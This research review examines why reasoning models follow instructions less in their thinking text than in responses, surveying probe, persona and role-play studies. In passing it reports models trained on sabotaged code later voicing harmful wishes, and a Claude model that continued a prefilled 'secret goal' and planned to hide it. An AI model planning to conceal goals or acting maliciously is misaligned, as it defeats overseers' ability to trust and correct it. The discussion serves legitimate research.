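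Charles Ye, posting as charlescye, agreed with much of this. He replied that the probes measure an effect of the model's internal role feature and that the probes' directions don't cause that feature. His team's steering experiments had looked promising at first but proved unreliable. He argued that the paper's causal claim, that misjudging a role changes behavior, doesn't depend on the probe having found the right direction for steering.

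Ye's evidence is an experiment that kept an instruction's wording fixed and varied only the text around it. The instruction's user score predicted whether the model would obey. The score was measured before the model had written anything, so the model's behavior can't have caused it. A hidden common cause would have to change with the real markers, change with the surrounding text and influence obedience, and Ye thinks that anything meeting all three conditions would be the perceived role, or part of it. He compares the approach to *instrumental variables*, a technique economists use when they cannot manipulate a cause directly and instead vary something that influences it.

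The technique works only if what researchers vary affects the model's behavior solely through the role it perceives. Surrounding text could also make an instruction look more official or more suspicious, which might change the behavior whatever role the model perceived. Ye acknowledges that the experiments on writing style are harder to interpret, because rewording a passage changes many things at once. Those experiments are the closest to the register hypothesis, so its claim that perceived register affects compliance still lacks direct evidence.

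### What markers do to neutral text

Markers matter more when the wording gives no clue to the source. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 neutral descriptions with no instructions and no "I" or "you". They presented each one as a message from the assistant, the user or the system, and compared the activations it produced in 25 open models.

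They wanted to know whether a model sets its own messages apart. Let *D*ᵤₛ be the distance between the activations for the user and system versions of a text, and let *D*ₐᵤ and *D*ₐₛ be their distances from the assistant version. The ratio

*R*ₐ = *D*ᵤₛ / ((*D*ₐᵤ + *D*ₐₛ) / 2)

is small when the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version stands apart. If the first two are one unit apart and each is four units from the assistant version, the ratio is 0.25. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B it is 0.26 after the first layer, although the words themselves are identical.

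Thirteen of the 25 models set their own messages apart in this way. Seven of those could also identify their own messages when asked who had written them, and no model could do so without the internal mark. For instance, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the others.

Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six models. In each layer, they took eight directions that distinguished the model's own message and replaced the activations along them with those from the user version. The models stopped recognizing the message as theirs. The reverse edit made them more likely to claim a user's message, by very different amounts across models. Changing eight random directions had much less effect.

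The edits also changed behavior in a guessing game in which the model was never asked who had written anything. In one message, the writer said they had chosen a secret number. The model should have waited for a guess if it had written that message, or made a guess if the user had. In every version of the game that met the researchers' conditions for a fair test, at least one edit moved the model toward the predicted role, and none moved it the other way.

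These edits succeeded where Mogford's had failed, and one of the six models was gpt-oss-20b. Li and colleagues changed more than a single direction but far less than the whole activation, which may be why their edits were strong and specific enough. The edits show that a model's representation of a source can cause behavior. But Li and colleagues compared the assistant with the user, whereas the register hypothesis concerns two kinds of text by the same model. The behavior they tested was also playing the right part in a game, which is different from obeying a formatting instruction.

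One of their controls involves thinking markers. When Qwen3.8-27B runs without thinking, its template puts an empty thinking block in front of the model's earlier messages. All 64 layers set the model's own message apart when the block was present, but only nine did after it was removed, and the probability of "you" fell from 79% to 10%. A pair of markers with nothing between them therefore had a large effect on how the model represented the text that followed.

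Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *The Self-Correction Illusion* that labels can also change how a model responds to a mistake. They put a false claim, such as a wrong product in a sum, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then presented the same claim, word for word, as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to point out the error, and the most effective label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points.

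Part of that increase may come from repeating the claim in a separate message, which draws attention to it. In a control experiment on one model, Chen and colleagues found that a boundary around the claim helped even without a role label, and that adding the label helped further. The effect was weaker in the two reasoning models. gpt-oss-20b already pointed out 77% of the errors in its own reasoning, and no label made a significant difference. In Qwen3-30B, only the memory label made a significant difference, adding 30 points.

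The findings fit together if markers and style both feed into a single estimate of the role. Suppose a model is deciding between thinking text and user text. Thinking markers raise the log-odds of thinking text by 2, user markers lower them by 2, and a note-like style raises them by 5. With these invented numbers, the probability of thinking text would be:

| Style | Thinking markers | No markers | User markers |
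|---|---|---|---|
| Note-like | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95% |
| Neutral | 88% | 50% | 12% |

The markers are equally strong in both rows, but they make a visible difference only when the style is neutral. If compliance depends on this estimate, moving the delimiter should help most when a model reasons in plain textbook prose and least when it writes terse notes.

### Why a model might learn style instead of markers

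Template markers are a perfectly reliable guide to a text's role, yet models also use other cues. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models learn roles, suggests why. The researchers trained small Llama and Gemma models to treat the system message as an instruction and the user message as material to work on, even when the user message looked like an instruction.

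The training seemed to succeed, but the models had learned a shortcut. During training, tasks such as checking grammar had appeared in the system message, and the models carried out those tasks wherever they appeared. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the output stayed largely the same.

Adding swapped examples to the training data removed this shortcut but exposed another, in which the model obeyed whatever came nearest the beginning. In one test, inserting a few harmless sentences before the main instruction cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%. The same problem appeared when the researchers kept the words the same and changed only the numbers that encode each token's position. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern with their probes. Text looked less like a system message the later it came, and inserting more system markers didn't help.

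Making the markers more distinctive had little effect. Wang and colleagues gave the Llama model extra training on how it represents the delimiters, and its scores on four tests changed by between −1 and +3 percentage points. Creating a gap in position between the system and user messages worked better overall. It raised one of those scores from 33% to 62%, but lowered another from 90% to 85%.

Wang and colleagues guess that pretraining is responsible, because it gives a model a lot of practice at recognizing the beginning of a text but very little with chat delimiters. Ye also suspects that models inherit much of their behavior around roles from pretraining, which would make that behavior hard to override with later training. If so, a model learns what private notes look like long before it learns what a thinking marker is for.

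The same ambiguity affects thinking text. *A Theory of Prompt Injection* explains that developers gave thinking a separate role because a response should be clean and concise, while reasoning needs room for mess and dead ends, and it is hard to reward both in the same text. As a result, in training, terse exploratory writing nearly always appears between thinking markers and polished writing nearly always appears after them. A model could learn that instructions don't apply to text between the markers, or that they don't apply to text that reads like notes. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so only an experiment that varies markers and style separately can show which one a model has learned.

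### Reading a text and writing one

The probes measure how a model represents a completed text, whereas compliance depends on what the model does as it writes. When the model starts its thinking text, it has an opening marker but no earlier thinking whose style it could judge. The marker makes the usual first words likely, and those words then become evidence about what kind of text this is. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that the first token can influence how long the thinking text runs. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) that changing the opening can also make models follow many instructions more often, though it does little for an instruction to leave out a particular word.

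A marker could therefore have little effect on finished text and still be the reason the model wrote it in that style. In an experiment on recasting, a new delimiter might raise compliance only by leading the model to start in a different style, so researchers would need to check how the text begins before attributing the increase to the delimiter itself.

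## Whose voice the thinking text is in

A reasoning model's thinking text and response might be the private and public words of one character. In a novel, readers expect a detective's private notes to come from the same person who speaks in the final chapter, even if the notes are clipped and addressed to nobody. The thinking text might instead have a different speaker from the response, or no speaker at all. If the habit of following instructions belongs to a character, it should affect only the text that character writes.

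### Characters learned in pretraining

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that to predict text well, a base model has to learn to write as a wide range of characters. These characters, which they call *personas*, include real politicians, forum users and science-fiction robots. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant persona, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, credit the idea to earlier writers and aren't sure how complete an account it is.

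Under this theory, each training example is evidence about the Assistant. If *x* is a prompt, *y* the completion that training rewards and *k* a kind of character, a strict version of the theory treats training as Bayes' rule:

*P*(*k* | *x*, *y*) ∝ *P*(*y* | *x*, *k*) *P*(*k*).

Training shifts weight toward characters who would probably have written *y*. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view goes somewhat too far, but it explains some odd results. Models trained to slip security flaws into code have later expressed a wish to harm people, because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. Models don't do this when the training prompts openly ask for flawed code, since writing it on request is no sign of malice.

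By the same logic, many dialogues in which the Assistant does as the user asks are evidence of an obliging character, who should at least try to think without commas when asked. That holds only if the thinking text is the Assistant's own thought, and Marks and colleagues call it "unclear" whether models treat it that way. Their alternative is "an internal computation instrumental in simulating Assistant behavior". Nothing in the theory implies that such a computation would follow the user's instructions.

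They raise the question while discussing whether thinking text will stay readable, but don't try to settle it. Some of their other examples are relevant. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat template, it continued the line as part of a data file for a programming notebook. It didn't write a poem because, although the request was clear, nothing in the context indicated that the Assistant should reply.

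The Assistant's traits can also appear outside its own turn. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would get a probability exercise, which it tends to prefer, and tails meant a harmful programming task. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held over many variants, whereas the base model usually gave each outcome a probability of around 50%. Marks and colleagues suggest leakage as one possible explanation, meaning that training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes. Thinking text is part of the Assistant's turn, so traits that leak into the user's message should appear there too. But a preference between two tasks is simpler to carry over than a rule the model has only just read.

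Marks and colleagues also describe a case in which Claude Opus 4 did treat thinking text as a character's private thoughts. They started its thinking text with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", then planned how to keep the goal hidden. Its response was ordinary and helpful. Claude's training is unlikely to have rewarded wanting to make paperclips, which is a stock example of a dangerous AI's goal, so the model was presumably choosing a plausible secret for an AI character. But the supplied opening had already introduced an "I" with a secret, and the model might have written something with no character in it if it had started the text itself.

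The thinking text and the response can also disagree. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its thinking text, began its response by calling it incorrect, and then took that back. Few people would think "yes, that's correct" and then say the opposite. Marks and colleagues guess that the model had learned two inconsistent things about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it tends to answer "No" to simple arithmetic questions.

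### A planner behind the Assistant

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, whom Marks and colleagues credit among others with earlier versions of their idea, thinks Claude's thinking text reads as if the Assistant character is writing it. To nostalgebraist, the thinking text of OpenAI's models reads like the work of a separate author who is "dispassionately planning what the assistant character ought to say", and who often uses "I" but doesn't take the character's point of view. Nostalgebraist finds this unsettling and also sees it as a practical weakness, apparently because it leaves the user little room to shape how the model approaches a problem.

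The separation seems especially sharp in OpenAI's o3. According to one reader of its thinking text, the author never takes "you" to mean itself, so it treats every instruction as meant for the assistant. If that were true of reasoning models in general, it would explain the compliance gap by itself. A researcher who had worked with unpublished samples objected that this isn't always true, and thought o3 often used "Myself" as a name for whoever was doing the thinking. In a sample from before its safety training, o3 had to decide how to answer a question about itself, and wrote "I can approximate ChatGPT's reasoning", as if ChatGPT were somebody else. But its system prompts begin by telling it that it is ChatGPT, which may be the only reason the name appears. Other phrases, such as "I (as ChatGPT)", are hard to assign to either the author or the assistant.

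The persona selection model allows for such a planner. Marks and colleagues consider the possibility of an "actor", a persona that itself plays the Assistant. A faithful actor would set its own goals aside and portray the character as well as it could. If thinking text is in an actor's voice, we should expect low compliance there and high compliance in the response. The actor would keep commas out of the Assistant's lines but would have no reason to keep them out of its own notes.

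This turns nostalgebraist's impression into a prediction that models whose thinking text stays in the Assistant's voice will follow more instructions in that text, relative to how well they follow instructions in responses.

Existing scores don't clearly support the hypothesis. Some researchers linked the relatively high compliance of Claude models in OpenAI's test to the similarity between Claude's thinking text and its responses. But newer Claude models comply less than older ones, and the high-scoring older models include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose thinking text Anthropic had left out of its character training. If Claude's thinking text has since come to sound more like Claude, compliance fell as that similarity increased. The most compliant recent model in Cheng's comparison was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nostalgebraist's contrast doesn't cover the Gemini family.

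Training pressure could also produce both the voice and the compliance. Developers who grade thinking text the way they grade responses would probably make it sound like the Assistant and follow instructions more often, so the two would be correlated even if the voice had no effect on compliance. A contributor to the online discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* understood from one of Anthropic's risk reports that the company had stopped directly rewarding thinking text for looking aligned, but still trained new models to imitate text shaped by that reward.

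A user can change how a model thinks without giving any rule about it. In nostalgebraist's experience, coding agents often push through a hard task on intuition, but after an angry message from the user, the next thinking text sometimes starts with something like a resolution to think much more carefully. The model then thinks for longer and checks more assumptions. An actor would react the same way if the user's anger showed that the Assistant's work had to improve, because more careful thinking improves the work in a way that leaving out commas does not.

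The same writer also finds that in open-ended research discussions, a model's thinking text often shows awareness of doubts that its confident response leaves out. The two texts could have different speakers, or they could just as well have one speaker who is more candid in private.

Comparing model families would require raw thinking text, because a summary is in the voice of the model that wrote it. Judges who didn't know which model had produced a passage could rate whether its writer was the Assistant or someone writing about the Assistant. The passages should come from ordinary prompts, so that obedience to a formatting rule couldn't influence the ratings. Researchers could then measure compliance on other prompts. Even a strong correlation between the ratings and compliance would be hard to interpret, because there are only a few families and they differ in size, training data and length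 of thinking text.

Training two copies of one open model would be a more convincing test. One copy would learn from thinking text in the Assistant's voice, and the other from text in a planner's voice with the same reasoning steps and about the same length. Neither set of training text would include instructions about thinking text. If voice matters, the copy trained on the Assistant's voice should follow such instructions more often.

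### The Assistant Axis

Judges' ratings depend on how the text sounds, but a measure of the model's internal state could catch a change of persona that the wording hides. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) that seems to track how close a model is to its usual Assistant persona.

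Lu and colleagues began with a list of 275 roles, including "consultant", "bard" and "ghost". For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged whether each response had taken on the role. They discarded responses that hadn't, then averaged the activations over all the tokens in the remaining responses to get a vector for the role. They did the same for responses in which the model had no role or had instructions to behave normally.

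The axis is the difference between the two kinds of average. If *d* is the average activation of the default Assistant and *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ are the vectors of the fully adopted roles,

*a* = *d* − (1/*k*)(*v*₁ + … + *v*ₖ).

Projecting an activation onto *a* gives a score, which is high when the model is in its usual persona.

The direction isn't an artifact of the subtraction. When Lu and colleagues looked for the main line along which the role vectors varied, without using the default Assistant, they found nearly the same line in every model, with correlations between models above 0.92. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The default Assistant was only 3% of the way in from one end, but near the middle on the other main dimensions. Gemma's base model had almost the same dimensions, as the persona selection model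 would predict.

Lu and colleagues also steered the models by adding a multiple of *a* to the activations at every token. Steering toward the Assistant reinforced helpful and harmless behavior, while steering away from it made the models more willing to take on other identities. For example, when asked to be a lawyer, an unsteered model would typically offer legal advice as a language model, but one steered away from the Assistant was more likely to stop identifying as an AI. Stronger steering in this direction often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Scores on the axis stayed high during coding and how-to questions but fell during some other ordinary conversations, especially when users were distressed or pressed the model to reflect on its own workings.

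All of these measurements concern responses. Lu and colleagues built the axis by averaging activations over response tokens, and they tracked conversations by projecting response activations onto it. Two of the three models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3, don't write separate thinking text. Qwen 3 32B can, so it would be the natural model to start with. Researchers could compute the score for the thinking text and the response to the same question, then check whether thinking texts with higher scores follow more instructions.

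The axis might not distinguish a planner from the Assistant. Evaluators, reviewers and analysts lie at the Assistant's end, and a dispassionate planner resembles all three. Thinking text of the kind that nostalgebraist describes in OpenAI's models could therefore score as high as a response. A low score would be evidence that the thinking text isn't in the Assistant's voice, but a high score could come from either the Assistant or a character with a similar temperament. Clipped style could also affect the score, as it did with the role probes. A direction built from planner-voiced and Assistant-voiced versions of the same reasoning would be a better test than the existing axis.

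### Role-play

When a user tells a model to be a pirate, the response should sound like a pirate. If the thinking text is the character's own thought, it should sound like a pirate too.

Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, tested 24 models on six role-play benchmarks in English and Chinese. Seventeen took each benchmark twice, once answering directly and once after reasoning step by step. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on the other two. Models built for reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, generally did poorly. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo plays the pirate Jack Sparrow, who hears that someone has stolen his boat. Answering directly, the model wrote that the boat was "temporarily misplaced". After reasoning, it had Sparrow say he would steal it back, which is in character but less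 funny.

Feng and colleagues examined 50 cases from each benchmark in which a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse with reasoning than without it, and they identified two causes. The model had to reason and play a role at the same time, which drew attention away from the role, and the structured, formal style of the reasoning carried over into lines that should have been vivid. Because they looked only at failures, they can't tell how common either problem is. Their benchmarks also score the answers, so the study offers only indirect evidence about the voice of the thinking text.

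Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did rate the thinking text in *Thinking in Character*. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B on dialogues for 95 characters from films and television. One version learned to answer directly, and another learned to write plain thinking text first by imitating a reasoning model. Their own method added two kinds of training. *Identity* training used examples that the reasoning model wrote when instructed to think with the character's emotions, experience, standpoint and motives. *Style* training taught the new model to prefer factual thinking in analytical scenes and more personal thinking in dramatic ones.

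The table shows each version's average score on CharacterBench, a role-play benchmark, and GPT-4o's 1-to-5 rating of how closely the thinking text kept to the character.

| Version | Role-play score | Thinking text keeps to character |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking text | 3.19 | |
| Plain thinking text | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Plain, made to think longer | 3.05 | 3.56 |
| Style training only | 3.49 | 3.61 |
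| Identity training only | 3.60 | 3.81 |
| Identity and style training | 3.69 | 3.83 |

Plain thinking text improved role-play in Tang and colleagues' study, which seems to contradict Feng and colleagues. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues' model had learned to think about role-play, whereas Feng and colleagues' reasoning models had learned mostly from tasks such as mathematics and code. The benefit disappeared when Tang and colleagues forced their model to continue by replacing the end of its thinking text with words such as "wait". GPT-4o rated the extra thinking as keeping to the character as well as before, but its coherence fell from 2.71 to 2.53. Muddled reasoning therefore explains the lost benefit at least as well as the model forgetting its character does.

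Identity training accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the thinking text. Alone, it brought the rating to 3.81, and adding style training raised that only to 3.83. This is weak evidence that a model's thinking text takes on a character more readily when training specifies who is thinking rather than how the thinking should sound. The differences are modest, the judges are models, and all the versions come from one small model. The published scores also probably contain a copying error, since the version without thinking text and a rival method have identical results on all 13 measures.

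Neither study asked the models to follow a rule about their thinking text, so neither can show that a model that thinks in character would also follow such a rule. A model told to play a pirate can plan its lines in plain English and still do what it was asked. Tang and colleagues did show that training can change the voice of thinking text, and their method could be used to train the in-character copy for the two-copy experiment.

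### When a willing character fails

People who are asked not to think of a certain word usually think of it, but that isn't evidence that the thought is someone else's. Similarly, a model that uses a forbidden word in its thinking text might be portraying an Assistant who wants to comply but can't. If so, the failure wouldn't be evidence about whose voice the text is in.

Marks and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss strange mistakes. Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. The number may also have nothing to do with the character, as when it is part of a coded message. Only the last explanation would count against the view that the author is trying to portray someone. Marks and colleagues conclude that their theory predicts humanlike intentions, while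 the model's abilities limit how well it carries them out.

If a user forbids commas and one appears in the thinking text, the same three readings are possible. The model may be portraying an Assistant who doesn't apply formatting rules to private thoughts, or one who tries to follow them but slips. Or the text may be scratch work that belongs to no character, or to a planner the rule was never meant for.

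If the Assistant thinks as people do, its thinking should follow the types of instruction that people can follow in thought. People think in a language, but not in capital letters or JSON. A model that portrayed human thought faithfully would therefore switch to French when asked but ignore requests for capital letters or JSON, as DeepSeek-R1 did in ReasonIF. But R1's language reward explains this result equally well. The prediction also doesn't fit gpt-oss-20b, which never ended its thinking with a set sentence before Kwon and colleagues trained it to, although a person can do this easily.

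Compliance rates alone can't separate willingness from ability. If *w* is the probability that the writer of the thinking text tries to follow an instruction and *e* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and if nothing passes by accident, the compliance rate is

*c* = *w* × *e*.

A writer who tries 90% of the time and succeeds in 10% of those attempts has a compliance rate of 9%, the same as a writer who tries 10% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those attempts.

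The effect of light training hints at which factor is low. METR fine-tuned four reasoning models on about 240 examples each, and their average compliance with kinds of instruction outside the training data rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Among the largest gains were those for avoiding certain words, the nearest equivalent to the request not to think of a word. As in Kwon and colleagues' experiment, so few examples are unlikely to have taught the models a new skill. Compliance also rose for adding a supplied sentence to the reasoning, which takes almost no skill, so a willing writer should have managed it before training. Both gains suggest that the untrained models often weren't trying. However, training could have raised *e* as well as *w*, by teaching the models to keep track of a rule while they worked. More than 90% of the thinking texts still failed after training, and METR's figures don't show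 whether the models were trying in those cases.

Counting how often the thinking text breaks an instruction, rather than how many texts pass, would come closer to showing whether the writer is trying to follow it. Suppose that a model normally puts commas in 60% of the sentences in its thinking text, and that an instruction to avoid them lowers this to 10%. Nearly every long text would still fail ReasonIF's all-or-nothing test, but the drop would clearly show that the writer was trying. If the figure stayed at 60%, the instruction would have had no effect on the writing, and it would be hard to believe that the Assistant was willing to comply but had poor self-control.

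OpenAI observed models remarking that they had broken a rule and then carrying on. Such remarks could come from a writer who is trying to follow the rule and failing, like someone told not to think of a word, or from a planner describing a rule that applies to someone else. "I used a comma again, I need to stop" treats the instruction as applying to the writer, whereas "the assistant must avoid commas" treats it as applying to someone else. If models mostly write the second kind of remark and their comma rate doesn't change, the willing-failure objection becomes much weaker.

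## Recasting thinking text as response text

The register hypothesis predicts that a model will resume following instructions about its reasoning if it writes that reasoning as response text. But recasting can mean moving the reasoning into the response, rewriting it as an explanation, or telling the model who will read it. An experiment that makes all these changes at once can show that recasting works, but not which change made it work.

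### Moving, restyling and naming a reader

Consider a puzzle. Putting a 5 in front of a certain two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. A model might write this between its thinking markers:

> Okay, 5 in front, so 500 + n. That's 9n − 12. So 8n = 512, n = 64. Check: 564, and 576 − 12 = 564. Good.

*Moving* the reasoning means having the model write the same notes after the marker that opens the response. *Restyling* leaves the text between the thinking markers but turns it into an explanation:

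> Call the two-digit number n. Putting a 5 in front of it adds 500, so the new number is 500 + n. This has to equal 9n − 12, which gives 8n = 512 and therefore n = 64.

*Naming a reader* changes only the prompt, for example by telling the model that a tutor will read everything it writes, including the part before the answer.

Moving the notes tests the missing-reward explanation. Restyling them tests the version of the register hypothesis based on style, and naming a reader tests the version based on the recipient. In practice, the changes are hard to separate, because a model told that a tutor will read its notes may start writing in full sentences.

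When Kwon and colleagues tested the response in ReasonIF, they changed the reasoning's location, its audience and probably its style at the same time. The higher compliance in the response fits the hypothesis. But the response was also a write-up, and probably a shorter one, of a problem the model had already worked on in its thinking text, which might also explain the difference.

The response comes after the thinking text, so it is farther from the instruction, yet the model followed the instruction more often in the response. Distance alone therefore can't explain the gap, because an influence that faded with distance would have made compliance lower in the response. Length can still explain part of the gap.

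### Reasoning that starts in the response

A cleaner test would make the model solve the problem in the response, with no thinking text before it. An empty thinking block can do this. According to *HyperThink* (2026), the response can still contain a step-by-step solution. *TACLer* (2026) instead fills the block with the sentence "Okay, I think I can solve it directly."

Switching off thinking doesn't reliably change the style, though. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) finds that hybrid models, which let the user turn thinking on or off, can still produce long deliberation and reflective phrases in the response when thinking is off. This is useful for testing the register hypothesis because it puts note-like text in the response, but researchers would have to check the style of each text instead of assuming it from the setting.

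Reasoning moved into the response could also be longer than an ordinary response, and the extra length alone could lower compliance. *TACLer* argues that a model trained only to skip its thinking may compensate by writing more steps in the response.

In May 2025, Fu and colleagues published MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems, each with one, two or three instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. Most of the 23 models they tested had thinking markers, but three small Qwen models didn't, so all of their reasoning was response text. Those three satisfied every instruction on only 7.6% to 9.1% of the problems. Two Qwen models of similar sizes that had learned to think from DeepSeek-R1's output satisfied every instruction on 17.1% and 26.4%.

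The models without markers reasoned in their responses and still scored low, so moving the reasoning there may not improve compliance much by itself. The comparison is rough, because two of the three specialize in mathematics and may have had little practice with instructions. Their responses also had to contain all the working, whereas the models with markers could leave most of it in their thinking text.

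### How thinking affects the response

Two studies from May 2025 found that reasoning often makes the response itself less compliant with instructions. The register hypothesis doesn't explain this, because the response addresses the user whether or not thinking text comes before it.

*When Thinking Fails* tested models on the same instructions twice, once answering directly and once reasoning step by step first. It scored only the answers. In the May 2025 version, 13 of 14 models followed IFEval's instructions less often after reasoning, and the average drop was 5.6 percentage points. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Mixtral rose from 53.0% to 56.4%. On ComplexBench, which combines instructions so that one can depend on another, every model did worse after reasoning.

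Most of these models had no trained thinking mode and reasoned only because they were prompted to. Built-in thinking had much smaller effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without thinking and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%, though those two models also differ in training.

The researchers read more than 1,500 cases to see what had changed. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording rules, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model focused on content and neglected a simple rule, or when it added something helpful that broke one, such as an English translation in an answer meant to be entirely in another language.

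They also measured *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes the next one. If *N* tokens in the prompt state the rules and the model has *L* layers, the average attention to the rules when the model writes token *t* is

*α*ₜ = (1/(*L* *N*)) Σₗ Σⱼ *a*ₗₜⱼ,

where *a*ₗₜⱼ is the weight that layer *l* gives to the *j*-th of those tokens, averaged over the parallel attention units in the layer. In most cases, attention to the rules during the answer was lower after reasoning. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the drop was larger on average when reasoning had made compliance worse, especially in the early and middle layers.

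Some of this drop is arithmetic, because the attention weights across all earlier tokens add up to one, and any text between the rule and the answer takes a share. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 200-token prompt, each token would receive 0.5%. After 800 tokens of reasoning, each would receive 0.1%, so attention to the rule would fall even though it was weighted the same as everything else. The larger drop in the failures is more informative, but a correlation in a small model doesn't establish that lower attention caused the failures.

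More text before the answer doesn't necessarily reduce compliance, because what the model does with that text matters as well as its length. When the researchers had models review their reasoning and answer and revise them if necessary, IFEval scores rose for 11 of the 14 models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.6% with no reasoning, 57.7% after ordinary reasoning, and 74.3% with the review step.

Fu and colleagues found a clearer effect of length in MathIF. The best of their 23 models, Qwen3-14B, satisfied all the instructions on 50.7% of the problems, and in the three models they examined closely, compliance fell as the thinking text grew longer. Because harder problems also tend to produce longer thinking, Fu and colleagues tested length directly by adding "Wait" whenever a small model tried to stop thinking. Its average compliance with individual instructions declined steadily as the number of forced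 continuations rose from two to eight. *When Thinking Fails* found no meaningful relationship between compliance and reasoning length, perhaps because most of its models weren't built to write very long reasoning.

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues repeated the instructions at the end of the thinking text, just before the response:

| Model | Instructions followed: before | After repeating | Problems solved: before | After repeating |
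|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 59.3% | 70.0% | 63.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% | 21.7% | 31.7% | 22.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 13.6% | 14.5% | 51.9% | 30.0% |

The response had the same reader and followed the same marker in both conditions, so register probably doesn't explain Qwen3-32B's gain. Putting the rule closer to the response probably helped, although repeating it may also have helped by emphasizing it. All three models lost accuracy, which supports the interference explanation.

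All of these models are old. A June 2026 follow-up, *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, also uses models from 2025, but it has a better control because it turns thinking on and off in the same model. With thinking on, the share of IFEval prompts where the model followed every instruction fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points in five Qwen3 models. In four of Tencent's Hunyuan models, the share stayed level or rose by up to 3.3 points.

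Those small averages combine larger changes in opposite directions. In the Qwen3 models, thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points for rules that require planning, such as a word count, and lowered it by 8.5 points for rules about exact form. The exact-form rules include those on capitals, commas, language and a set closing phrase, which are four of ReasonIF's six instruction types. When the study compared only answers whose lengths were within 10%, 20% or 30% of each other, the 8.5-point drop shrank to about 2 points. Length therefore accounts for much of the drop, although this comparison leaves out the cases where thinking changed length most.

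The study also examined cases where thinking had made a response break an exact-form rule. After the model read the prompt, the study replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from the run without thinking, then had the model write everything again. In 52% of the cases, at least one such replacement restored compliance. Some of the damage may therefore come from how the model reads the prompt in thinking mode, before it writes any thinking text. However, a random disturbance might also change the outcome in a borderline case, as it did in Mogford's experiments on roles.

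Thinking also has mixed effects on a related skill in newer models. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests models on tasks that involve individual characters. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking, while thinking made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on four tasks. These tasks measure accuracy, not whether a model follows a separate instruction.

Thinking more plausibly affects the response through length, distraction and planning than through the habits of private notes carrying over. Carryover might explain a small loss, but it wouldn't explain why compliance with planning rules improves. The effects of length, distraction and planning may exist alongside any effect of register, but they are much smaller than the 42-point gap in ReasonIF, so they are unlikely to account for all of it.

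A result from Puerto and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They trained Qwen 3 8B on reasoning that they had rewritten to follow instructions, such as using bullet points or sounding like Albert Einstein. On IFEval, compliance rose from 39% to 76% in the thinking text but fell from 87% to 47% in the answer. The answer still addressed the user, so having an addressee wasn't enough to keep compliance high. Puerto and colleagues suspect overfitting here too. When they switched to a different set of trained weights at the closing think marker, compliance was 76% in the thinking text and 86% in the answer.

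### What a new style costs

Even if restyling restored compliance, it could make the reasoning worse. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata interrupted nine open reasoning models partway through their thinking text, altered the text and let each model continue. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models had originally solved.

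One of the seven alterations was a change of style. A Qwen model without special reasoning training reworded everything up to the interruption, with instructions to keep every step. For example, the opening "Okay, so I need to solve this problem where" became "To solve this problem, I need to find". The other alterations included random characters, an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia and a false mathematical statement.

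The models usually recovered from all of them. But in mathematics, the change of style lowered the success rate more consistently than the others did, even though it was supposed to be harmless. The drops were smaller in science and logic.

The likely reason is that rewriting removed expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in ordinary thinking text questioned the reasoning so far, compared with 7% in the rewritten text and 8% in what the models wrote next, so the models continued in the more confident style. Remarks like "Check: 564" in the puzzle above can disappear when notes become an explanation. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an early rewrite raised by 3 percentage points the share of problems that the models mostly got right.

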